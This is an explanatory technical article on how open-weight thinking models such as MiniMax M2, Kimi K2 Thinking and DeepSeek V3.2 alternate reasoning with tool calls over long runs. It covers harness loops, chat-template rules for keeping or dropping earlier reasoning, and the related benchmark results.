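# Interleaved reasoning and tool calls over hundreds of steps in open thinking models

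## Background: open models that reason and use tools

In interleaved thinking, a large language model works through a long task by writing out some reasoning, requesting an action such as a web search, reading the result, and repeating these steps until it writes an answer. American companies offered this first, in closed models that customers could use only through the companies' servers. From late October 2025, three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, released open-weight models that work the same way. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine its output). MiniMax and Moonshot both describe runs of hundreds of steps.

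### Tokens, tools and the software around the model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Moonshot's K2 Thinking has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. Given a text, the model computes the probability that each token comes next. Software picks one and adds it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The model generates its reasoning, tool calls and final answers this way.

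The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can read at once. A model carries nothing over from one request to the next, so anything needed at step 200 must be in the window then, including the user's instructions, earlier reasoning, and retrieved web pages. Moonshot AI says K2 Thinking has a 256K-token window. Over 300 steps, that averages less than 900 tokens per step for reasoning and results combined, and a single web page can easily be longer than that.

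Long texts also require a lot of computation. In the standard design, full attention, the model compares each token with every token before it, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small added indexer that scores all the earlier tokens, so that the main model attends only to the 2,048 with the highest scores. For a text of L tokens, this reduces the main model's work from the order of L² to the order of L × 2,048. The indexer's own work still grows with L², but it needs much less computation. MiniMax kept full attention for its M2 model after trying sliding windows, which limit some layers to nearby text. MiniMax's *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that sliding windows lowered the score on one long-text test from 90 to 72 at 128K tokens but did not change it at 32K, so tests on short texts would have missed the drop.

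A model can only produce text, so other software has to fetch pages and run programs for it. The developer lists the available tools in the text the model reads, giving each tool's name, description and arguments. Moonshot's sample code for K2 Thinking has a single tool, which takes the name of a city and returns the weather. When a user asks about the weather in Beijing, the model writes a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and the argument "Beijing". The surrounding program runs the tool, adds the result ("Sunny") to the conversation history and sends the whole history back to the model. A step is one completion by the model, together with its tool calls and their results. A trajectory is the record of all the steps and the final answer.

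That surrounding program is called the harness. Moonshot's sample harness is a few dozen lines of Python, while Anthropic's Claude Code and Moonshot's Kimi Code are harnesses for programmers, with many more tools and rules. The harness matters more in some cases than in others. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the company's later model K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, in Kimi Code and 67.3 in a minimal public harness. But Moonshot warns that K2 Thinking may fall short of its published scores when used in the chat window on kimi.com, where the harness offers fewer tools and allows fewer steps.

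The harness stores the history as a list of messages, each with a role: system for standing instructions, user for the person's messages, assistant for the model's output, and tool for tool results. The model takes one continuous text as input, so the chat template, a piece of code that comes with the model's files, joins the messages and inserts special markers where each one begins and ends. The template can also leave out parts of the history, especially old reasoning, and models differ in how much old reasoning their templates keep.

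### What thinking adds, and how developers train it

An ordinary chat model starts its answer with the first token it generates. A thinking model generates tokens in the same way, but developers train it to write out its reasoning first, sometimes for tens of thousands of tokens, so that the answer can build on intermediate results and corrections of earlier mistakes.

Moonshot's own tests compare K2 Thinking with K2 0905, a version of Kimi K2 that answers without thinking. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions across many subjects, K2 0905 scored 7.9% without tools and 21.7% with them, while K2 Thinking scored 23.9% and 44.9%. Tools alone added about 14 points and thinking alone 16, but the two together added 37, more than the sum of the separate gains. This suggests that reasoning makes tools more useful, though the comparison isn't clean because K2 Thinking also went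 through further training. Thinking also makes the output longer. DeepSeek counted about 24,000 tokens per problem for K2 Thinking on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and about 16,000 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Developers get this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at the same task, a program or another model scores each one, and training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse ones less. In DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, an attempt counts as good or bad only relative to its group. If attempt i earns the reward Rᵢ, its advantage is Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R), the reward minus the group's average. For example, if two of eight attempts are right and earn 1 each, and the other six earn 0, the average is 0.25. The tokens of the two right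 attempts then have an advantage of +0.75, and those of the other six −0.25. The method needs a way to check results, but no written solutions for the model to copy. If the model always solves a task, or never does, every attempt has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from it.

### From ReAct to the open models

The idea of alternating thoughts and actions predates thinking models. In ReAct (2022), Shunyu Yao and colleagues prompted a model with a few worked examples, each a sequence of written thoughts, actions and results. The model then continued in the same pattern, without needing to be trained for it.

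DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 with open weights in January 2025. It used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, but without tools. R1 arrived four months after OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, and powered the first consumer chatbot to show its full reasoning before answering, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025).

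Open models combined reasoning with tool use later than closed ones did. OpenAI's o3 could call tools in the middle of its reasoning in April 2025, and Anthropic's Claude 4 models offered thinking between tool calls from May. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, a preview released that September, scored 89.3% on the AIME without tools but 58.1% when Moonshot AI tested it with Python. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools raised its score only from 19.8% to 20.3%. This was probably because V3.2-Exp could use tools only with its thinking switched off. DeepSeek then trained the final V3.2 to think during tool use, and in DeepSeek's own tests it scored 25.1% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 40.8% with them.

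### Three releases in late 2025

MiniMax released M2 in late October 2025. Moonshot AI followed with K2 Thinking on 6 November and DeepSeek with V3.2 in December. In its comparison table for V3.2, DeepSeek included only two other open models that could think during tool use, M2 and K2 Thinking.

All three are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialised sub-networks but pass each token through only a few. The total parameter count determines how much memory a model needs, and the active parameter count determines how much computation each token takes. M2 has 229.9 billion parameters and activates 9.8 billion. MiniMax built the whole series around a low active count, which helps in a run of hundreds of steps because the harness has to call the model at every step. K2 Thinking has a trillion parameters and activates 32 billion. Apart from its sparse attention, V3.2 has the same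 architecture as the older DeepSeek-V3, so it has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion.

Not everyone can easily download and run models this large. In *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) gives the download size as 594 gigabytes and cites a developer who reported running the model on two Mac Studio computers, each with 512 gigabytes of memory, at about 15 tokens a second. At that speed, a 24,000-token answer takes nearly half an hour. Willison also calls the licence "not quite open source". He explains in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) that Moonshot's version of the permissive MIT licence requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2".

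### What replaced them, and where open models stand

A year later all three have successors, most of them several times larger.

| Model | Release | Parameters, total / active | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | late October 2025 | 229.9B / 9.8B | 192K |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 1T / 32B | 256K |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 671B / 37B | 128K |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (preview) | April 2026 | 1.6T / 49B | 1M |
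| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026, weights in November | 2.8T / 104B | 1M |
| MiniMax M4 | 3 December 2026, weights still to come | 2.74T / 66B | 1M |

Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and K3 in July. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, which used reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. MiniMax built M2, M2.5 and M2.7 on the same base before moving on to M3 and M4. DeepSeek's V4 also comes in a small version, V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was updated in October. The main change in V4 is that it needs less computation and memory to handle long text. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimates that, with a million tokens in the window, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the memory for stored text that V3.2 would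 need. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored close to the best closed American models before K3 appeared, which contradicted a common view that Chinese models were at least six months behind, according to Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* (2026).

K3.1 Pro is the leading open-weight model as of early December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where K3.1 Pro has 337 points and the best public closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, has 368. An Anthropic model had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

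By Raschka's figures, the gap between open and closed models has narrowed, although DeepSeek's researchers wrote in December 2025 that it seemed to be widening. R1 was 130 days behind when its weights were released, K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 64. Raschka notes that the companies may have had private models at the same level earlier.

K3.1 Pro's results also vary widely between benchmarks, which a single index doesn't show. Moonshot reports that it scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, close to Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, however, K3.1 Pro scores 38.1% and GPT-6 Astra 68.1%. Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 real sessions in which users gave K3.1 Pro long tasks, places it first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1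 Pro 开放权重*.

M4 may change the ranking of open models, but probably not how far they trail closed ones. According to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026), MiniMax concedes that it is well behind the best models outside China and hopes to publish M4's weights within a few weeks.

An index score doesn't measure how many steps a run can last, though. Information about run length comes mostly from the developers' own descriptions. The best known is Moonshot's figure of 200 to 300 tool calls in a row for K2 Thinking, which leaves open what in the training of these models produced runs of that length and who besides the companies has checked.

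## How a run alternates reasoning, tool calls and results

### The loop and its stopping rule

A run of 300 steps repeats the same short loop as a run of two. The sample harness that Moonshot AI published with K2 Thinking, which uses a Beijing weather tool, shows the whole loop. The model reads the history and writes its reasoning, followed by a tool call or an answer. The server returns this completion with a label giving the reason it ended. If the label is "tool_calls", the harness adds the completion to the history, runs the tool, adds the result with the ID of the call that produced it, and calls the model again.

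When the model writes an answer without a tool call, the label changes and the loop ends. The sample code doesn't count steps or check whether the task is done, so the run lasts as long as the model keeps calling tools.

DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, a guide for developers who use V4, describes nearly the same loop and shows a short example run. The user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. In its first completion, the model reasons that it needs today's date and calls a date tool, which returns 19 April 2026. In the second, it works out that tomorrow is 20 April and requests the forecast. In the third, it writes the answer. When the user then asks about Guangzhou, the model takes the date from the history and needs only two completions.

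Nothing guarantees that a model will stop. It may keep repeating a call with identical arguments and get nothing new from it. Kimi, Moonshot's site for developers, recommends first checking whether the harness added every result to the history with the right ID, since the harness may be at fault.

Harnesses often limit the length of a run for this reason. The example in Kimi's *Thinking Models* allows 10 completions, to prevent infinite loops. *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of tasks in services such as GitHub, allows 100 steps or one hour. Moonshot also limited the number of steps in its own tests of K2 Thinking. The length of a run therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

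A run can also end by accident. If a completion runs out of tokens during the reasoning, it contains no tool call, and a harness that checks only for tool calls will treat the run as finished. Kimi recommends allowing at least 16,000 tokens per completion to leave room for the reasoning and the answer.

### Reasoning after each result

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* writes a trajectory as a sequence:

τ = (r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, ..., r_T, a_T, o_T)

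Here τ (tau) is the trajectory and T is the number of steps that use tools. At step t, rₜ is the reasoning, aₜ is the action (the tool call) and oₜ is the observation (the tool's result). The model generates each piece of reasoning from everything before it, so r₃ can draw on the earlier reasoning in r₁ and r₂ as well as the result o₂. The formula omits the final answer, which comes after o_T. In its account of reinforcement learning, MiniMax instead uses *a* for a whole completion, including its reasoning.

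The main alternative is to do all the reasoning before the first action, which gives the sequence (r, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, ..., a_T, o_T). In an invented example that shows the difference, a user asks the model to fix a shop's daily report that gives total sales of zero for 3 March.

| Step | Reasoning (r) | Tool call (a) | Result (o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The import of that day's sales probably failed. If the sales table has no rows for 3 March, run the import again. | Count the rows for 3 March | 1,204 rows |
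| 2 | The import worked, so don't repeat it. The report must be skipping these rows. | Read the report's code | It adds up only rows with the status "paid" |
| 3 | Perhaps these rows have another status. Compare them with the day before. | List the statuses for 2 and 3 March | 2 March: "paid". 3 March: "PAID" |
| 4 | The capital letters are the problem. Make the code ignore them and run the report again. | Edit the code and run the report | Total for 3 March: 48,310 |
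| 5 | The total is no longer zero and the cause is clear. | None | None: the model writes its answer |

The first result contradicts the guess that the import failed, so in r₂ the model drops that guess and changes the plan. If it had kept the guess despite the row count, it would have run the import again. The report would still have shown zero, and the table might have contained every sale twice.

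A model that reasons only at the start can still adapt to results, though MiniMax says it can't. It reads o₁ before it writes a₂, and even models that don't think at all can change course after an error message. But without r₂, the model has to go straight from the row count to the next call, with no space to work out what the count means. That inference is small in the example, but it gets harder when the result is a long web page or a hundred lines of error messages.

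According to MiniMax's *Aligning to What?*, a model needs to think between calls because the environment keeps producing errors and new information, which the model has to diagnose and adapt to. A week after M2's release, MiniMax (2025) advised developers to let the model think after each result instead of only at the start, and described the run as a cycle of planning, acting and reflecting. The model usually reflects and plans in the same piece of reasoning, as in r₂ above, where it interprets one result and chooses the next call.

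The amount of reasoning a model writes at each step varies. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) uses a benchmark harness that makes reasoning optional at every step. In DeepSeek's weather run, most of the reasoning passages are only a sentence or two long. On a harder task, Kimi reports that K2 Thinking solved a PhD-level mathematics problem through 23 interleaved rounds of reasoning and tool calls. The extra reasoning uses tokens and time, according to *Interleaved Thinking* in the documentation for vLLM, a widely used program for running open models.

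### Several calls in one step

One completion can contain more than one tool call. The model writes all of these parallel calls before it sees any of their results, so no call can use another's result. If the model already had the date, it could request the weather in Hangzhou and Guangzhou together. But requests for the date and tomorrow's forecast have to be sequential, in separate steps, because the forecast tool needs the date as an argument.

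Moonshot's sample harness runs the calls in a completion one after another. They still count as parallel here because the model cannot reason between them. A faster harness can run them at the same time. According to Kimi, its models tend to make independent calls in parallel, which saves some tokens. MiniMax encourages parallel calls in training by rewarding the model for finishing sooner than a reference time.

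A run with 300 tool calls could have 300 steps, with a chance to change the plan after each, or 30 steps with ten calls in each. In practice the numbers of steps and calls are often close. The models that Wu and colleagues tested averaged 16.2 steps and 17.4 calls per task. The original Kimi K2, which is not a thinking model, averaged 26.95 steps and 26.22 calls. It can have fewer calls than steps because the last step of a finished run has no calls.

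Moonshot also reports scores for a "heavy" mode of K2 Thinking, which runs eight whole trajectories in parallel and then combines their outputs into one answer. This multiplies the number of calls per question without making any single run longer.

### DeepSeek's comparison of thinking and non-thinking

DeepSeek-V3.2 can use tools with its thinking switched on or off, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* compares the two modes on seven benchmarks. Four of them cover quite different kinds of work:

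- **SWE-bench Verified** gives the model the code of a real project and a problem that someone reported on GitHub. The model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass.
- **Terminal-Bench 2.0** has 89 command-line tasks, such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system. Each runs in an isolated container and has its own tests, as *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) explains.
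- **MCPMark** has 127 tasks in five environments: Notion, GitHub, a file system, a PostgreSQL database and a web browser. The "MCP" in its name is the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software.
- **Tool Decathlon**, or Toolathlon, has 108 tasks across 32 applications with 604 tools. In one of them, the model has to find homework in a teacher's email, run each student's Python file and enter a grade of 10 or 0 in the course system. Instructions often leave out details that the model must find in the applications.

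In MCPMark and Tool Decathlon, a script checks the state of the files, databases and accounts after the run ends, so a convincing final message isn't enough to pass.

| Benchmark | Non-thinking | Thinking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.1 | 73.1 | +1.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.1 | 46.4 | +9.3 |
| MCPMark | 26.5 | 38.0 | +11.5 |
| Tool Decathlon | 25.6 | 35.2 | +9.6 |

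Thinking makes almost no difference on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek's scores there ranged from 72 to 74 across several harnesses and both modes, so the one-point gain is within the variation between set-ups. The other three gains are much larger. One possible explanation is that DeepSeek trained V3.2 on many repairs of real GitHub issues, while the tools and environments in the MCP tests were new to the model. A model may need to reason more when it hasn't practised with the tools.

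The gain doesn't simply grow with task length. Li and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 took 7.5 tool-calling turns per task on MCP-Universe (another of DeepSeek's seven benchmarks), 18.5 on MCPMark and 26.8 on Tool Decathlon. DeepSeek's gains on the three were 7.3, 11.5 and 9.6 points, respectively. Three benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in much more than length.

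The Terminal-Bench result also depends on the harness. Both scores in the table come from Claude Code. The benchmark's own harness, Terminus 2, sends keystrokes to a terminal that stays open between steps, according to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026). Non-thinking V3.2 scored 39.3 with Terminus, higher than in Claude Code. DeepSeek didn't report a thinking score with Terminus because it is incompatible with the way V3.2 keeps its earlier reasoning. Comparing the best reported score for each mode reduces the gain from thinking from 9.3 points to 7.1.

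Even the larger gains don't show how much thinking *between* calls helps. The non-thinking mode leaves out all reasoning, including any before the first call. A long initial plan might account for much of the improvement, but DeepSeek's comparison has no condition in which the model thinks only at the start. DeepSeek also used different models to generate the training examples for each mode, so some of the gap may come from better examples. Finally, the thinking mode may benefit simply from more computation, because the comparison doesn't hold the number of tokens equal.

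Other training also matters. On Tool Decathlon, Li and colleagues measured 20.1% for the earlier V3.2-Exp, which could use tools only in non-thinking mode. V3.2 reached 25.6% in the same mode. The two figures come from different testers, but they suggest that about a third of the rise from 20.1% to 35.2% did not come from thinking during the run.

At least one flaw may instead have made the gain from thinking look too small. DeepSeek found that V3.2 often checked its own work repeatedly in the MCP tests, until the run no longer fitted in the 128K-token window. This happened especially in MCPMark's GitHub and browser tasks, and it lowered the scores. With less repetition, or a way to continue past the window, thinking might have added more than the 11.5 points in the table.

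A cleaner experiment would give one model the same total number of reasoning tokens in every run and vary only whether the tokens come before the first call or are spread between calls. Developers can't fully switch off thinking in some newer models. K3, for example, always thinks, and Kimi lets them choose only low, high or maximum effort. MiniMax ran a related experiment on M2. The model thought between calls in both conditions but had access to its earlier reasoning in only one.

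## Which earlier reasoning the model gets to read again

In one condition of that experiment, M2 wrote reasoning before each tool call as usual but could not read it in later steps. This can happen to any model, because at step 13 a model can read its reasoning from step 12 only if the harness saved it and the chat template put it back in the prompt.

The tool calls and their results normally stay even when the reasoning is removed, so the model can recover some of what it loses. In the example of the shop's daily report, the model at step 3 could still see that it had counted 1,204 rows for 3 March, and it could easily work out again that the import had succeeded. But some things exist only in the reasoning, such as why the model rejected an approach that it never tried. *Kimi K3 Quickstart*, a guide from Together AI, which hosts open models, describes a case in which K3 chose a number in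 its reasoning but didn't include it in its reply. When the next request left out the reasoning, K3 made up a new number.

### Two ways to update the history

M2 is meant to run with this rule, which comes from *The MiniMax-M2 Series*:

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ⊕ [assistant(rₜ, aₜ)] ⊕ [tool(oₜ)]

Hₜ is the history that the model reads at step t, and ⊕ means adding something to the end of it. As before, rₜ is the reasoning, aₜ the tool call and oₜ the result. The alternative leaves out the reasoning:

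Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ⊕ [assistant(aₜ)] ⊕ [tool(oₜ)]

Suppose the instructions, tool descriptions and user's task take up 2,000 tokens, and each step produces 300 tokens of reasoning, a 50-token call and a 500-token result. The history then grows by 850 tokens per step under the first rule, which keeps the reasoning, and by 550 under the second, which drops it.

| Step | Tokens read, reasoning kept | Tokens read, reasoning dropped |
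|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 2,850 | 2,550 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 3,100 |
| 100 | 86,150 | 56,450 |
| 200 | 171,150 | 111,450 |

M2's 192K-token window would have room for about 230 steps with the reasoning and about 350 without it.

These numbers are based on the model writing 300 tokens of reasoning per step whether or not earlier reasoning is dropped, but dropping it can make the model write more. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that when old reasoning was dropped at each new round, the model reasoned through the whole problem again before every tool call. If that doubled the reasoning to 600 tokens per step, a 200-step run would generate 120,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 60,000. The template would drop the extra tokens too, so they wouldn't fill the window, but the model would still have to generate them one at a time.

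### The rules by model family

Here, a turn is everything from a user's message to the model's answer, so one turn can contain hundreds of steps. (MiniMax sometimes uses the word for a single step.) The newer models all keep their reasoning throughout a turn, but they differ in what happens to it when the user writes again.

| Model | Old reasoning after a tool result | Old reasoning after a new user message |
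|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's rule, applied to tools | Dropped | Dropped |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kept | Dropped |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Kept | Kept if the conversation uses tools, otherwise dropped |
| MiniMax-M2, as MiniMax describes it | Kept | Kept |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Kept | Dropped by the published template |
| Kimi K2.6 | Kept | Dropped unless the developer chooses to keep it |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Kept | Kept |
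| GLM-5.2 | Kept | Kept for subscribers to the coding plan, dropped by default for others |

R1's rule of discarding earlier reasoning made sense for a chatbot without tools, because a new question rarely depends on how the model reached its previous answer. In a run with tools, every result starts a new round, so the rule discards the model's reasoning before the task is finished.

V3.2 therefore deletes old reasoning only when a new user message arrives, and it keeps the calls and results. This works well if the user makes one request and waits. If the user asks the model to fix the shop's daily report and then the weekly one, V3.2 begins the second task with a record of what it did but not why. DeepSeek changed the rule for V4, which keeps all its reasoning across user messages once tools are involved. In a conversation without tool calls, DeepSeek's server still ignores old reasoning,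 even if the developer sends it. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4 Encoding* documents a function that deletes reasoning in this way, removing it from every assistant message before the last user message and leaving the tool results alone.

Moonshot has changed its rule about earlier reasoning several times. A test by bigmoyan, in *Rendered text for moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Thinking seems not correct*, shows what K2 Thinking's template does in an ordinary chat. The user asks for the capital of France, gets an answer and then asks about Chile. When the template renders the second question, it keeps the thinking markers before "The capital of France is Paris" but leaves nothing between them. An online playground rendered the same messages with the reasoning intact.

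Moonshot AI's template for K2.5, the next model, searches backwards through the messages for an assistant message without a tool call, which it treats as a finished answer. It removes the reasoning from that message and all earlier ones, and keeps everything after it. This usually has the same effect as V3.2's rule, except when a user interrupts a run. Suppose the user adds "leave the March data alone" at step 40. V3.2's template would delete the reasoning from all 40 steps, while K2.5's would keep it because the model hasn't yet given an answer.

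K2.6 lets developers choose whether the model can reread its reasoning from earlier turns. By default, the server ignores that reasoning to save context and money, but it keeps it if the developer sets the "keep" option to "all", according to Moonshot AI's *Using Thinking Models*. K2.7-code, a version for programming, no longer has this option and always keeps its reasoning, according to Moonshot AI's *Model differences*. Moonshot AI's *Use Thinking Models* says that K3 and K3.1 Pro do the same.

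By default, whether GLM-5.2 can reread its reasoning from earlier turns depends on which Z.ai server the developer uses. According to Z.ai's *Thinking Mode*, the server for coding-plan subscribers keeps that reasoning and the standard server doesn't, though developers can change the setting. From GLM-5.4 on, Z.ai keeps the reasoning by default on all its servers.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have all moved towards keeping more of the model's earlier reasoning. Longer context windows probably helped, since DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot's K3 can both read a million tokens. The companies say in their guides that keeping the reasoning gives the model continuity and improves performance, but the guides don't include scores with and without it.

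### Why client programs lost the reasoning

The template can include earlier reasoning only if the harness sends it back. A week after M2's release, MiniMax reported that many users were getting worse results than they should because their programs didn't return the model's reasoning. It blamed Chat Completions, the format OpenAI introduced for exchanging messages with its models, which many other companies' servers now accept. The format has standard fields for a reply's text and tool calls, but none for sending reasoning back. A harness that copies only the standard fields into its history loses the reasoning, and the run continues without an error message.

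Anthropic's format has a place for reasoning, but MiniMax found that many programs using the format left the reasoning out, and that support for models other than Claude was weaker.

Developers of open models got around the problem by adding their own field, but they didn't agree on a name. MiniMax calls it "reasoning_details", while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi call it "reasoning_content". vLLM's sample code uses "reasoning", and Together AI accepts either "reasoning_content" or "reasoning" for K3. OpenAI's Python library doesn't define the extra field, so Moonshot tells developers to check whether a message has it before reading it. The simplest solution is to add the server's whole message to the history instead of rebuilding it from selected fields, which DeepSeek's sample code does in one line.

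Xiaomi's server rejects a request to its MiMo models with a 400 error if the conversation includes tool calls but leaves out the reasoning that went with them. Xiaomi's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products* explains that a model without its earlier reasoning may follow instructions less well and hallucinate more. The notice, which includes a sample run from May 2026, lists eleven affected products, including Cursor, Codex and GitHub Copilot CLI. Xiaomi was working with their developers on updates.

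DeepSeek's server does the same for V4. On the day V4 came out, a user started a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor titled *Compatibility with DeepSeek model's design to return reasoning content after tool calls*. Another user who joined the thread observed that V4 seemed to fail when it made a tool call. This is expected, because a run has no earlier reasoning to return until its second request.

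An error like this makes a model unusable in some programs, but it prompts their developers to fix the problem. When a program drops reasoning without an error, the problem can last much longer. Hugging Face's chat client was still dropping reasoning between tool calls after K3's release in July 2026. Its developers then changed it because, according to chat-ui's *Preserve reasoning and replay tool history across turns*, the Kimi K2 and K3 models rely on their earlier reasoning in each round of tool calls and get worse without it.

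### When a tool result looks like a user message

A template can delete the model's reasoning even when the harness returns all of it. Roo Code, a coding assistant, and Terminus, Terminal-Bench's harness, send tool results in user messages instead of messages with the tool role. V3.2's template treats each of these messages as a new request and deletes all the reasoning before it. After ten commands, the model has ten results and none of its earlier reasoning, as under the second of MiniMax's rules.

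DeepSeek recommends turning thinking off in harnesses like Terminus, where the model can't reread its earlier reasoning. That is why V3.2's Terminal-Bench 2.0 score with thinking on, 46.4, comes from Claude Code, and its only Terminus score, 39.3, is with thinking off. A Terminus score with thinking on would have been useful, because a result no higher than 39.3 would suggest that reasoning helps little when the model can't reread it.

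DeepSeek V3.2 got nearly the same score on SWE-bench Verified in Roo Code as in other harnesses. DeepSeek doesn't say whether thinking was on during the Roo Code test. If it was, losing the reasoning after every tool result barely lowered V3.2's score.

V4's new rule keeps reasoning across user messages only in conversations with tools. A harness that sends tool results as user messages may not trigger the rule, so the model may still lose its earlier reasoning. DeepSeek still advises turning thinking off in such harnesses.

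K2.5's template has a similar weakness, because it treats any assistant message without a structured tool call as a finished answer. If the harness has the model write its commands as ordinary text, the template treats every message as an answer and removes its reasoning. This may also have affected K2 Thinking. Moonshot's model card reports a score of 47.1 on Terminal-Bench with "simulated tools (JSON)". If those calls were plain text and K2 Thinking's template works like K2.5's, the model got that score without access to its earlier reasoning.

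Alibaba's Qwen3 avoids the problem in some cases. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us*, its template finds the last user message that isn't a tool result and keeps all the reasoning after it. A tool result with the user role therefore doesn't cause that reasoning to be dropped, as long as the template can recognise it as a tool result.

Testers often run every model in the same harness to make comparisons fair, but that harness may let one model reread all of its earlier reasoning and another none of it.

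### What MiniMax measured

MiniMax published the results of its experiment in November 2025. M2 took five benchmarks with its earlier reasoning and again without it.

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 87 | 64 | +23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | +12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | +7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | +6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | +2.2 |

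In τ²-bench the model deals with a simulated customer while using a company's tools, and in BrowseComp it searches the web for facts that are hard to find. M2's gain in points was almost twice as large on τ²-bench as on BrowseComp. People often quote MiniMax's relative gains instead, which are 35.9% for τ²-bench and 40.1% for BrowseComp. The relative gain is larger on BrowseComp only because M2 started from a lower score there.

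The smaller differences could be partly chance, and MiniMax gives no margins of error. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so the 2.2-point difference is 11 problems, about as much as V3.2's score varied between harnesses. MiniMax's later report uses a version of GAIA with 103 questions. If the company used the same version here, the 7.8-point difference on GAIA is eight questions.

The τ²-bench result is too large to dismiss like this, but the score of 87 doesn't match the 76.9 that DeepSeek lists for M2, which is an average over the benchmark's three categories (airline, retail and telecom). MiniMax may have used only one category, in which case the 23-point difference doesn't represent the whole benchmark. A large effect is still plausible, because the simulated customer keeps sending messages and the model has to remember over many exchanges what it has worked out about the customer's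 problem.

The gain on SWE-bench may be small because much of the model's progress in a coding task is saved in the files it has edited, and it can reopen them or rerun the tests. In a web search, the pages remain in the history, but the model's judgement that a lead was worthless may exist only in its reasoning.

MiniMax's later paper, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), reports consistent gains from keeping the reasoning, with especially large ones in deep search and software engineering, but gives no figures. The claim about search agrees with the BrowseComp result, but the 2.2-point improvement on SWE-bench isn't large. MiniMax may have tested a later model or harder coding tasks for this paper. Without the scores, the 2025 table is better evidence.

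### Does this show that keeping reasoning is better?

MiniMax's results show that M2 scores lower when its earlier reasoning is removed. Part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format rather than the missing ideas, because M2 was trained on examples that included the reasoning and on few or none that left it out. The results therefore don't show that a model does better if its developers design it to keep its earlier reasoning.

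A model trained without its old reasoning might learn to compensate, for example by writing its conclusions in the visible text next to each tool call or by saving notes in a file. A fair test would train two copies of a model, one that keeps its old reasoning and one that doesn't, and test both copies under both rules. The most important comparison would be between the copies when each runs under the rule it was trained with. MiniMax tested only one copy, so its figures combine the benefit of keeping the reasoning with the harm from running a model under a rule it wasn't trained with.

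The mismatch seems to matter. Together AI explains that Moonshot trained K3 with its thinking history in place, and that K3's output becomes unstable without it. Together AI also warns against switching to K3 in the middle of a session with another model, because the history would then contain none of K3's own thinking. Quality drops in that case even though none of K3's own reasoning has been removed, which suggests that the form of the history matters as well as its content. This isn't a clean test, because the other model's reasoning may be missing too. Fireworks AI, another hosting company, advises anyone who trains a Qwen model with its thinking history to serve it in the same mode.

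M2's training may reduce the mismatch by giving the model some practice with incomplete histories. MiniMax's reinforcement learning system works with hundreds of harnesses, including some that shorten or rewrite the history, and it trains the model on the text the model read at each step. But it isn't clear how often only the reasoning was missing, or how much of this applied to the first M2, the model in the 2025 table.

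DeepSeek's observation is somewhat more direct evidence for retention itself, because DeepSeek was choosing between two rules for a model still in development. A model that has to reason through the problem again before every call wastes tokens, whatever format it was trained on. However, DeepSeek didn't publish measurements of the waste or claim that the answers got worse.

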